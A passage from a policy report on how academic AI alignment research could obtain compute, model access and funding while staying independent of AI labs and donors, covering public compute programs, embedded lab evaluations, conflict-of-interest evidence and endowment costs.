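| Pythia model | Days for one run | Complete runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 3 | 121 |
| 410 million | 12 | 30 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 20 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 5 |
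| 6.9 billion | 170 | 2 |

In a year, a researcher could run a comparison of two training methods ten times with the 1-billion-parameter model, but only once with the largest one. Without the tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model takes 41 days to train instead of 18. The largest Pythia model in the table also has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the biggest open-weight models, so the researcher's findings may not hold for those.

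Four GPUs are therefore enough for a lot of work on models that somebody else has trained, but not for learning much about how dangerous behavior develops while a large model is training, which is one of the field's more important questions.

### Applying for more chips

A research group that needs more computing power can buy machines, rent them or apply to a public program. In 2024, a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost less than $200,000 to buy, and reserving the same computing power from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. Public programs charge little or nothing, but researchers have to apply and wait, as computer scientists did for shared machines before the equipment grants of the 1980s.

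The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which NSF coordinates. By Allen and Taufer's count, it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Applicants write up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read. The program promises an answer within three months, and setting up the account takes another one to three weeks. Researchers must use their computing time within 12 months. A smaller start-up award takes two weeks to approve and lasts up to three months.

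These rules suit alignment research fairly well. Interpretability, security and trust are among the pilot's research priorities, and an applicant can hold several awards at once. Michael and Middelkoop rate one sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours as excellent, and four GPUs could not provide that much in a year. They criticize another for requesting 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines, or 72,000 GPU-hours, when the similar experiments it cited took only 1,000 or 2,000. A student on a four-year doctorate would still have to win at least four awards in a row.

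The pilot also has a useful protection for critics of the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies that contribute to it, and every contributor has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines. But applicants who ask only for government machines can have their proposals hidden from the companies.

NSF is now making the pilot more permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR*. The center will build a national portal, support users and coordinate the organizations that supply the machines. At $7 million a year, the award can pay for a capable staff but not for many new chips. In August 2026, NSF also announced a $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs. But Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) point out in *Open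 Science, Closed Models* that the national resource still has no permanent basis in law.

#### New York and Britain

Empire AI, New York's $500 million shared computing project, matters for alignment because the state's new center at Binghamton will rely on it. The project has 480 GPUs in two machines in Buffalo. Columbia University's *Empire AI* explains that GPU time is divided into units. An hour on an older GPU uses one unit, and an hour on a newer one uses two. Each member institution gets 700,000 units a year, enough for 20 researchers to each run four older GPUs nonstop. A new project at Columbia can start with up to 2,000 units, enough to run four older GPUs for three weeks. The price is 50 cents a unit, and Columbia pays half of that for its own researchers.

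A project that uses up its units can continue for free in a low-priority queue, where other people's work can interrupt it. This suits students, who can try out ideas without applying again. But at Columbia, only full-time staff eligible to lead research projects can apply, so a doctoral student or visiting researcher needs a professor willing to apply.

Empire AI's *Who We Are* says more than 300 projects are in the queue for its newer machine, which opened in August 2026. If 300 projects shared the full 6.3 million units equally, each would get 21,000, less than four older GPUs provide in a year. Empire AI hasn't announced a reserved share for the Binghamton center's 80-odd scientists. The University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) says a much larger third machine should be running by late summer 2028.

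Britain has more public chips for AI. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448, according to the OECD, and Cambridge has a second machine. A first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, about the same as running four or five GPUs nonstop. Much larger awards exist. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists one of up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, as much as four GPUs would provide in 40 years. An alignment researcher would have struggled to get it, because the call, which closed on July 17, 2026, was for using AI in science, with priorities such as materials, nuclear fusion and medicine.

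UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder, ran another call for awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. It had 2 million GPU-hours to give away, enough for 13 to 40 projects, and tied the call to government aims such as safer streets and clean energy. The awards did not cover salaries. The supply should grow, since the government has promised to expand its AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

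#### Nvidia's gift and company credits

Nvidia's gift to British AI safety research provides $50 million of computing power a year for five years. At Amazon's 2024 price for reserved A100s, about $1.86 an hour, that would buy 27 million GPU-hours a year. It could give 770 researchers four GPUs each. The real number depends on which chips the British cloud companies supply and what price Nvidia puts on them. The recipients include Imperial College London and a laboratory that Imperial founded with Oxford and University College London, but Imperial hadn't said which projects would benefit when Carrillo reported the gift. (Whether gifts like this bias research is a question for the next section.)

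Frontier labs give researchers credits for querying their models, or free accounts called seats. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programs, most run by labs, and found that six didn't specify how long access would last.

| Supplier | Size | What one project can get | Wait | Length and renewal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | About 900 teams and educators in 2.5 years | Depends on reviewers and available machines | Up to 3 months, plus 1 to 3 weeks for setup | 12 months, then another application | Dahan and colleagues; Allen and Taufer |
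| Empire AI | 480 GPUs | 2,000 units to start, at Columbia | No published limit | More units on request, case by case | Columbia University |
| British machines | 5,448 chips at Bristol, plus Cambridge | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Depends on the call | 3, 6 or 12 months | Isambard-AI; OECD |
| Nvidia's gift | $50 million a year | Not yet public | Not yet public | 5 years | Carrillo |
| Credits and seats | Varies | Varies | Depends partly on the university | Often not stated | Lavinda |

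Nvidia's gift has the longest term in the table and is the only one specifically for AI safety. Alignment researchers compete for time on the public machines with people who study cancer drugs and wildfires. They can win time, but they aren't guaranteed it every year. A university that wants to promise a new professor computing power for a decade would probably have to buy some of it and use the public machines for occasional big experiments.

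### Do more chips make better research?

Some researchers doubt that a lack of chips holds universities back, and Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this view. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most GPU capability had 84 to 90 percent of the total, but they received only 27 to 32 percent of the citations and 20 to 33 percent of the awards. After adjustment for topic, year and conference, a tenfold increase in GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 points on a 100-point citation scale.

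Hao and colleagues are more inclined to think chips matter. They found that researchers with more GPUs had more papers accepted and more citations. But the two studies don't conflict much, because Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though the link was stronger for total processing speed. Neither study can show that the chips caused the success, since famous researchers at rich universities tend to have more chips and more success.

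A bigger problem is that both studies mostly count published papers, so a researcher who dropped an idea because it needed 500 GPUs doesn't appear in the data. Khandelwal and colleagues say that academic groups often don't attempt controlled experiments that require training a model from scratch. As an example of the consequences, they give CLIP, a model that connects images and text, which OpenAI released in 2021. People first credited its success mainly to a new training method, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that the method deserved less credit.

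An independent home for alignment research would exist in large part to check labs' claims. If a lab reports that a new training method makes its models more honest, outside researchers need enough chips to try the method with and without the ingredient that supposedly matters. Citation counts are weak evidence of whether researchers can run such tests.

Chips can also sit idle if nobody knows how to use them. Allen and Taufer point out that universities need technical staff to run expensive systems, and professors need time free from teaching to apply for access. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the top tier of American research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on NSF's shared machines, although the machines were open to researchers elsewhere. A small university might benefit more from an experienced engineer who can write good applications and keep experiments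 running than from another rack of GPUs.

A few GPUs and a good engineer are often enough for experiments on existing models. The lack of chips does limit training experiments, and the problem gets worse as the models worth studying get bigger.

### How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

Open-weight models have become a much better substitute for the labs' own. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in December 2026 the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one was about six months behind. These gaps are based on benchmark scores and vary by subject. Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

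For many questions, a model that is a few months old is good enough. If researchers want to know why models behave differently when they recognize a test, they can examine the internals of an open-weight model that does this. If they find the same mechanism in models from several companies, it probably exists in closed models too.

Open weights also suit an institution that is meant to last, because a university can keep a downloaded model for as long as it can store it. A company can retire a closed model or close a researcher's account, and then nobody outside can repeat the experiment. No lab can take back a downloaded copy because it dislikes a paper, though the license may restrict its use.

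But testing an open-weight model can't show whether a particular lab's safety claims are true. If Anthropic says that its latest model doesn't deceive users, researchers can't check that by testing Kimi, which was trained differently. The three-month figure also leaves out the labs' stronger unreleased models, so the true gap between what universities can inspect and what exists is longer, and outsiders can't measure it.

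Every open-weight model near the frontier exists because a company decided to give it away, and the next version might not be free. Even when the weights are free, a typical academic with four A100s can't load a trillion-parameter model. A public computing center could get around this hardware limit by keeping the largest open-weight models running and letting researchers inspect and change the internals remotely, much as MOSIS let universities share access to chip factories.

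### From an award to a working account

Researchers who want free access to a closed model have to find a program, apply and receive an award from a company or agency. Their university may then have to approve the software, its users and the data before the experiment can start.

Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the gap between winning an award and having permission to use it. Across ten programs, she found only three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, fewer than she had expected. The programs were usually clear about who could apply but much less clear about what came next. Depending on how strictly she counted, five to seven didn't specify who was responsible for how people used the access. In eight or nine, the public terms didn't show that a winner could start work without further action by a university.

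She also followed her own case. She had won a workspace for 25 people and wanted student researchers to use it with public scientific data. Her university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI products, so she asked whether the project was allowed. The system created a ticket, but when she stopped counting 18 days later, nobody had given her a substantive answer. This is a single case followed for a short time, and the answer could have arrived the next day. But the company could already count the workspace as given to science, even though nobody on the team had permission to do the planned work.

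The gap could be wider for alignment research, because a university office that takes weeks to approve a chatbot for reading chemistry papers may take longer to approve an experiment that tries to make a model lie or help with a crime. A center could save its researchers a lot of time by agreeing on standard rules with the IT and legal departments in advance.

The kind of award may also affect which models people study. Trišović and Sivaloganathan analyzed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers that acknowledged company credits were less likely to use open-weight models, while those that acknowledged hardware or time on shared machines were more likely to use and build on them. The credits may not be the cause, since researchers who already want to study a closed model have more reason to apply for them. Still, a center that relies mostly on credits for computing will probably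 run fewer experiments on models' internals.

### Terms of service and legal protection

AI companies' terms generally forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but some safety researchers have to try to do so for their work. A company that notices may suspend the researcher's account and could, in theory, sue. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account may choose a less risky topic because of the threat alone.

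*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Criminals might claim to be researchers, but universities or other trusted bodies could reduce this risk by vetting applicants. Companies would then not be the ones choosing the researchers.

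A law would protect researchers better than a voluntary promise, which a company could withdraw. But either kind of safe harbor would protect only people who test models they can already use, and wouldn't require a lab to give outsiders access to its unreleased models.

### Researchers inside the labs

In the fall of 2026, two frontier labs began to give some outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

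OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

These terms are better than the usual academic partnership with an AI company, which, according to Strauss and colleagues, requires corporate approval before publication. But they don't make researchers fully independent, because the lab decides whom to invite, has to agree to the scope, and presumably can let the arrangement lapse. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they have a legal right to be there. Researchers' independence also depends on how the labs use their right to redact. A lab could reasonably remove a technical detail that would help a competitor,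 but it could also remove the one number that makes a result convincing, and readers couldn't tell which it had done.

None of the organizations with these agreements is a university. A lab wants to know exactly who can see its secrets, which is harder at a university, where researchers teach, travel and talk to visitors. Many universities also dislike research that an outside company can censor or delay. Students would have the most trouble, because they need to publish to graduate and can't easily defend a thesis with parts withheld.

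A lab may still gain more public trust from a university's report than from a small non-profit's, because a tenured professor doesn't need the lab's approval to keep a job. To get comparable access, a university would probably have to name a few senior people, give them a year or two without teaching, and keep the work off its ordinary computers. It would also need a written agreement that limits what the lab can redact and how long it can delay a paper. If the lab insists on redactions, the published report should at least mark them.

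An easier route is to lend people to organizations that already have access. A professor on leave could work at METR for a year. The UK AI Security Institute has confirmed that it will test new models from developers such as OpenAI before release, according to Carrillo. It could take university researchers in the same way. The Binghamton center might eventually try something similar, since it is supposed to evaluate the most advanced models. But the duties that New York's new AI law puts on developers fall far short of letting a professor examine an unreleased model.

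Lending people would spread knowledge of how the labs work, though somewhat unevenly. A professor lent to a lab would return to the university with a much better idea of which experiments are worth doing, but might have to keep some of the reasons from the students who run them.

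## Who pays, and can the research still be independent?

A funder can influence research without asking anyone to change a result. It can choose which projects get money, decide who sees its data or models, or require a contract that lets it approve papers. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid subjects that would annoy it. A funder can also find scientists who sincerely agree with it and help them become prominent.

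The tobacco industry relied heavily on choosing which projects to fund as a way to influence research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes the industry's Council for Tobacco Research, which boasted in 1986 that it had given independent scientists more than $130 million, resulting in nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. A reviewer could have checked every paper for errors without noticing what research was missing.

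### Did gas money change what energy centers wrote?

In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, Almond, Du and Papp (2022) looked for bias in the wording of reports from 26 university centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds, to rate 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Centers with a lot of fossil fuel money sounded much more positive about natural gas than about wind or hydro power, and as positive about gas as the American Gas Association. Centers that depended less on such money sounded more positive about solar and hydro power than about gas.

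Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy is one of the centers with particularly large oil and gas donations. Jason Bordoff of that center and his Columbia colleague Geoffrey Heal published a rebuttal, *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence without identifying what the mood is about. It gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." When they had ChatGPT judge the attitude to gas in 1,556 sentences from the center, it rated 24 percent positive, compared with 68 percent for VADER. Roughly a third of the "sentences" were fragments of tables, page headers and the like.

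They also object that many centers in the comparison group focus on climate change, while Columbia's also studies gas markets and geopolitics. And the centers with less fossil fuel money sounded more positive about oil, which earns most of these donors more than gas does. Almond and his co-authors didn't highlight that result.

The criticism of VADER is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the two groups of centers differed, since VADER presumably made similar mistakes with both. Subject matter might explain the gap, because a report on gas markets probably uses more words like "growth" than a report on methane leaks. Bordoff and Heal ran ChatGPT only on their own center's sentences, so they can't say whether a better tool would eliminate the gap. The original study is therefore weak evidence of bias, but the rebuttal doesn't rule it out. A better test would follow the same centers before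 and after they first took the money.

Other evidence on oil and gas companies is scarce. *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that six researchers went through thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful about these companies, though the researchers thought those few showed a pattern of influence.

### Company money in computer science

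Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, partly to shock computer scientists who thought that peer review protected them. They looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Of the 33 in that group who had written about AI ethics, 19 (58 percent) had received one. That count rises to 32 if it includes past jobs and support during graduate school.

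Companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than singling out ethicists. In the same data, 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding had received company money, which is also 58 percent.

Reviewers disagreed about the paper. All the reviewers at one conference gave it the lowest possible score, while two of the three at another gave it the highest, according to *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021). Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial." Google replied that it had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years, many through open programs that let professors spend the money as they like. That is a good answer to the charge that a company controls the project it pays for, but a professor could still avoid a subject because she wants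 another grant.

The Abdallas admit that the comparison is imperfect. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions, but no similar collection exists for technology companies. Computing has also done a lot of good, which cigarettes arguably have not. The counts show who took money, but not whether it changed anyone's work.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. This may be because companies choose better researchers, but even then their choices have more influence on what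 everyone else reads.

Social media research is a useful comparison because the companies hold the data, much as frontier labs hold the models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, such as funding, a job or joint research. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This fits the worry that companies prefer research on their users' mistakes to research on their products, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't prove that money caused this pattern. In alignment, the equivalent would be many papers on how people misuse models and few on how the labs train them.

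The evidence on computing credits is thinner. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found a gap of only 3.8 percentage points in open-weight use, compared with a rate of about 82 percent among comparable papers, and only 940 papers acknowledged credits. Adjusting for model size halved the gap, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.1 points among papers with complete data on the authors' countries.

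Some of the AI safety and ethics researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* doubted the rigor and neutrality of industry research. They also valued the companies' staff and their data on how people use AI in practice. The study suggests that funders can shape a field without any commercial motive, too. It argues that calls for technical alignment research, including the Alignment Project's, discourage people from proposing experiments with human participants before they have written a word. (Its interviewees were probably more interested in such experiments than most of the field.)

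### Companies

OpenAI's $7.5 million makes up roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, enough for about 12 of its 60 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection and only lets the fund support more proposals that experts have already reviewed. If all the money is pooled, nobody can say which projects OpenAI paid for, so a researcher has little reason to please it.

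OpenAI makes a good case for paying outsiders. It thinks labs are best placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and ideas that don't fit any company's plans. If today's main methods fail, the world will need people who have been working on alternatives. But this division of labor is also convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves most research on frontier models to the companies that sell them. A university group that wants to check a lab's claims needs the access to frontier models that OpenAI treats as the labs' advantage.

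Microsoft's gift to New York University's Alignment Research Group is much smaller. In July 2026, the group joined a Microsoft alliance for testing AI systems and received $25,000 to spend as it likes, according to NYU (2026). That wouldn't pay for a doctoral student for a year, but it would buy 1.25 million short conversations with a model at $200 per 10,000. The group could easily do without the money, so the gift gives Microsoft little power over it. The relationship may give Microsoft more power if it leads to access or jobs that the group would be sorry to lose.

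Nvidia's gift of computing power to British safety research is harder to judge. Nvidia earns more when labs buy more chips, so it has a reason to dislike research that concludes labs should slow down. But chips can run any model, unlike credits that work only on one company's system. The research's independence depends largely on who chooses the projects and how much the recipients want the gift renewed after five years.

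Companies also know things outsiders don't, such as which safety methods failed and were never published. If universities refuse their money, someone else has to replace it or less research gets done. One researcher in *Studying People to Study AI* had a complete plan for a $300,000 experiment but couldn't run it after losing a major grant. For theory or for experiments on open-weight models, taking a lab's money through a pooled fund seems better than leaving the work undone. The case for taking the money is weaker for a group whose main job is to evaluate that lab's models.

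#### Professors with company posts

Under the definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a professor who also works for a company has a conflict of interest even if it never affects a decision. The concern is that the second job makes the professor's judgment less reliable. Such dual posts have been common at some institutions. According to the Abdallas, the faculty of the Vector Institute in Toronto has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia, and about a third of the institute's money came from industry.

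Readers don't always learn about these posts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article on how to regulate AI that didn't disclose the company posts of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. Anyone in the field would have known about some of these jobs, but a legislator reading the article might not.

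A professor who also works at a frontier lab may be the only person on campus who has seen an unreleased model, and can teach students a lot. But that professor shouldn't lead the university's assessment of the lab's models. If the lab pays partly in shares, a damaging result could cost the professor a lot of money. The professor's students may also hesitate to propose a thesis that could embarrass the lab.

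### One dominant philanthropist

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported far more published AI safety research than any other philanthropic funder. It doesn't sell AI models. It gave large grants to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when few others would. According to The Next Web, it was years ahead on AI safety because its early staff sympathized with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. A committee of cautious foundations would probably have moved more slowly.

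If a dominant funder's staff wrongly judge a line of research hopeless, the people who believe in it have few other places to apply. This can happen even if the staff punish no one and are right about most of the proposals they reject. Researchers may also be reluctant to criticize the funder in public, though it's hard to measure how often they keep quiet.

Some of this philanthropy also depends on how well the AI industry does. Coefficient holds investments in AI, according to the headline of the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the main donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is Coefficient's main funder. Donors in this position gain when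 AI companies do well, but that needn't make them hostile to critical research, since they have paid for a good deal of it.

The more practical danger is a crash. Chen asks how likely frontier labs are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on his questions got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another thought safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That could be true overall, but a university would still have to pay the people it had hired.

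Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 and changed its name partly because it now works with more donors. Having more donors should make its budget safer, but it helps research independence less, because donors who follow the same staff's advice will tend to start and stop funding the same things.

### Governments

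Governments have the most money, have no AI models to sell, and can pass laws that give researchers access to companies' systems. They already pay for much of the field that alignment draws on. Public and non-profit funders supported 51 percent of the conference papers from 2018 to 2022 that Gnewuch and Ruas examined, while companies supported 10 percent.

A government can withdraw research funding after an election, as the recent cuts to NIH grants and to Princeton's climate research showed. Alignment researchers could face similar hostility from a government that wants to speed up AI and dislikes their warnings, or from one that distrusts AI companies and dislikes a finding that a model is safe.

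Politicians can also put pressure on research they don't pay for. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse and false claims online, is a possible example. House Republicans subpoenaed Stanford's records in 2023, and conservative activists sued. By mid-2024, the observatory had lost its founding director and several other staff. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure and said that its founding grants were running out. The pressure and the loss of funding could both have contributed, since donors may avoid a center that attracts lawsuits. A small alignment center could benefit more from a university's promise to pay its legal costs than from another grant.

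The British government has a subtler conflict of interest, because its AI Security Institute both leads the Alignment Project and tests companies' unreleased models. The institute has no obvious reason to reject a good proposal in theoretical computer science, but it might be more careful about a project designed to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs. Nothing suggests that it has turned down a project for this reason.

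### The university itself

University money gives a researcher the most freedom, at least once the researcher has tenure. For example, Douglas Almond, who co-wrote the study of energy centers, is a professor at the same Columbia school as the center that objected to it. The school still employed him even though it took gifts for the center he criticized. His co-author Anna Papp was a doctoral student at Columbia, according to Gizmodo.

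But universities want to keep their donors. According to the Abdallas, Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A dean who has lost a gift this way may discourage the next group of students without being asked, even if no contract restricts what anyone says.

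Junior researchers also have to please their supervisors. One doctoral student in *Studying People to Study AI* had an adviser who mainly wanted better benchmark scores. The student planned to fit in the work they thought was important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Tenure protects an adviser's freedom to choose topics much better than a student's.

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should act as a counterweight to private interests rather than try to compete with companies at the frontier. This seems right for alignment, and it would make checking the labs part of a university's ordinary work. But if the university pays only the professor's salary, the professor has to find money for students, engineers and computing power elsewhere, usually from one of the other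 three payers.

### Which safeguards help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but the evidence on it is discouraging. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49 percent of the social media papers had industry ties, but readers could have identified those ties from only 20 percent of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties recent enough to report under the journals' time limits. A third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with such a tie, and none of the published papers mentioned it.

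Their definition is broad, since it includes having written a paper with a company's employee a few years earlier, which many scientists may not consider a conflict. But they probably also missed a lot of company funding. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that only 14 percent of the years of company funding appeared in public data. The energy centers at MIT, Columbia and Stanford weren't much more open, with only 23 percent of their reports between 2009 and 2020 acknowledging a funder.

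Even complete disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest. The Abdallas prefer cutting the financial ties, or at least reducing them severely. They suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments, much as bioethics is separate from medicine, so that technical researchers could still take company money. Alignment is harder to separate this way because much of it is technical and some requires access to the labs' models.

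A pooled fund would let universities keep taking company money with some separation from the companies. Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that a central body could manage industry funding for elite universities, though he wasn't optimistic that it would happen. If one university refuses company money on its own, the money goes to the others, so "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed." The Alignment Project already does something similar to pooling for one field, and *Studying People to Study AI* recommends that non-profits act as intermediaries between companies and researchers.

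Such a fund's independence depends on whether its reviewers can fund a project that the donors would hate. Appointing outside experts isn't enough, since the tobacco council also had distinguished scientists on its advisory board. An alignment fund could show its independence by publishing the subjects it excludes and by supporting some studies that test its donors' safety claims. Payments fixed several years in advance would also help, because a company couldn't stop them after the first embarrassing paper.

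Contracts should also protect publication. For example, a lab could have 30 days to point out trade secrets or dangerous details, with an outside referee to settle disputes, but no right to block the conclusions. We have little evidence on how well such clauses work, partly because databases don't include papers that companies block or that researchers are afraid to write. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) suggests that ethics review and registration of studies before they begin would reveal how much research companies leave unpublished. If a university group registered every planned test of a lab's model, outsiders would at least know which tests had no published results.

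A cap on any one funder's share would make a center more independent, but could cost it most of its funding in a field with so few donors. By June 2022, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had received $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and about $900,000 from two smaller funds. If no funder could provide more than half the total, the center could have accepted only $900,000 from Open Philanthropy. It would have had $1.8 million instead of $18 million, and done far less research. A cap that starts high and tightens over ten years would give a new center time to find other donors. The center could also spend its largest donor's money on equipment and short projects, and keep the university's money for permanent salaries.

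Limits on dual posts have much smaller drawbacks. A center could bar people who work for a lab or own shares in one from directing the center, choosing its projects or judging their employer's models, but still let them teach and give advice. It could also give every student a second supervisor with no ties to the first supervisor's company. Some excellent people would refuse to work under these rules, and a center with only one or two senior researchers might find that hard to accept.

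## What would it cost to fund a home for decades?

A full-sized alignment center would need an endowment of more than $150 million, and a single permanent professorship about $6 million. In 2026, American universities received several gifts for computing and AI that could have covered one or both, but the money went to computer science in general or to uses of AI in other fields.

### What an endowment has to earn

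The capital an endowment needs is the yearly cost divided by the payout rate. At a payout of 4.5 percent, each dollar of yearly spending requires about $22 of capital. In 2016, Stuart Russell estimated that his center at Berkeley could eventually spend roughly $7 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy. Endowing that budget would take $156 million. American consumer prices have risen by about a third since then, so the same center would now cost about $9.3 million a year and need $207 million.

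A rate of 4.5 percent is slightly cautious. Of the 195 institutions whose target rates appear in Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices FY 2025* (2026), 45 percent aim for exactly 5 percent, 21 percent for between 4.5 and 5 percent, and a quarter for between 4 and 4.5 percent. The *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* covers 657 colleges, universities and related foundations, whose investments returned an average of 7.7 percent a year over ten years. At that return, spending 4.5 percent would leave about 3.2 percent to keep up with rising costs.

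The main cost of a professorship is salary. At the universities that do the most research, the median full professor of computing earned $211,195 for nine months in 2025, according to CRA's *Faculty Salaries*. If benefits add 30 percent, the post costs about $275,000 a year. A group of ten could have two full professors, two assistant professors, three staff researchers and three postdoctoral researchers. At median salaries for these universities, with the researchers paid year-round, that group would cost about $1.9 million a year.

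| What the endowment pays for | Cost per year | Capital at 4% | Capital at 4.5% | Capital at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full professor | $275,000 | $6.9 million | $6.1 million | $5.5 million |
| Mixed group of ten | $1.9 million | $47 million | $42 million | $38 million |
| Ten full professors | $2.7 million | $69 million | $61 million | $55 million |
| Russell's center, 2016 prices | $7 million | $175 million | $156 million | $140 million |
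| Russell's center, current prices | $9.3 million | $233 million | $207 million | $187 million |

The first three rows leave out doctoral students, travel and compute, and they hold only if salaries rise no faster than the endowment. If computing salaries rose by 5 percent a year while the endowment grew by 3.2 percent, the payout would cover only about 71 percent of the same post's cost after 20 years.

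Universities often sell a named chair for less than it costs to fund. In one campaign, the University of Chicago asked donors for $2.5 million per chair, which a couple matched. At 4.5 percent, the combined $5 million yields $225,000 a year, enough for the median salary but not the benefits. At UW-Madison, donors gave $125 million, a couple matched it, and the university expected the total to produce more than $11 million a year. The number of fully endowed posts was due to rise from 142 to 300, so each new one would get about $70,000 a year, or a third of a professor's salary.

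A cheap chair like this can still help a university keep someone a company wants to hire. But it may only rename a post that the university was already paying for. A donor who wants one more alignment researcher on campus should get the university to commit to that in writing.

A crash can also reduce the payout from an endowment, though usually gradually, because most universities calculate the payout from an average of several years' market values. With a three-year average, a 30 percent fall in the investments cuts the next payout by about 10 percent, and further cuts follow if the market doesn't recover. NACUBO and Commonfund list investors' enthusiasm for AI among the reasons for recent returns. A collapse in AI shares could therefore hurt a center's endowment at the same time as donors whose wealth comes from AI.

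### Chips are a poor thing to endow

A professor hired in 2027 may still be doing good work in 2050, but the center's GPUs will be out of date within a few years. A center that buys $10 million of chips and replaces them every five years needs $2 million a year, or an endowment of $44 million, not counting electricity or engineers. Spending the $44 million at once would buy more than four times as many chips now.

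The endowed cluster would improve over time, since each new generation of chips does more per dollar. It would still fall behind what developing the leading models requires, because that cost has recently grown about 3.5-fold a year, faster than any normal investment. A donor with a fixed sum would do better to endow salaries and give the center money to spend on chips within a few years. The professors could also apply for time on public machines, which the center would not have to pay to replace.

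### What the donors of 2026 bought

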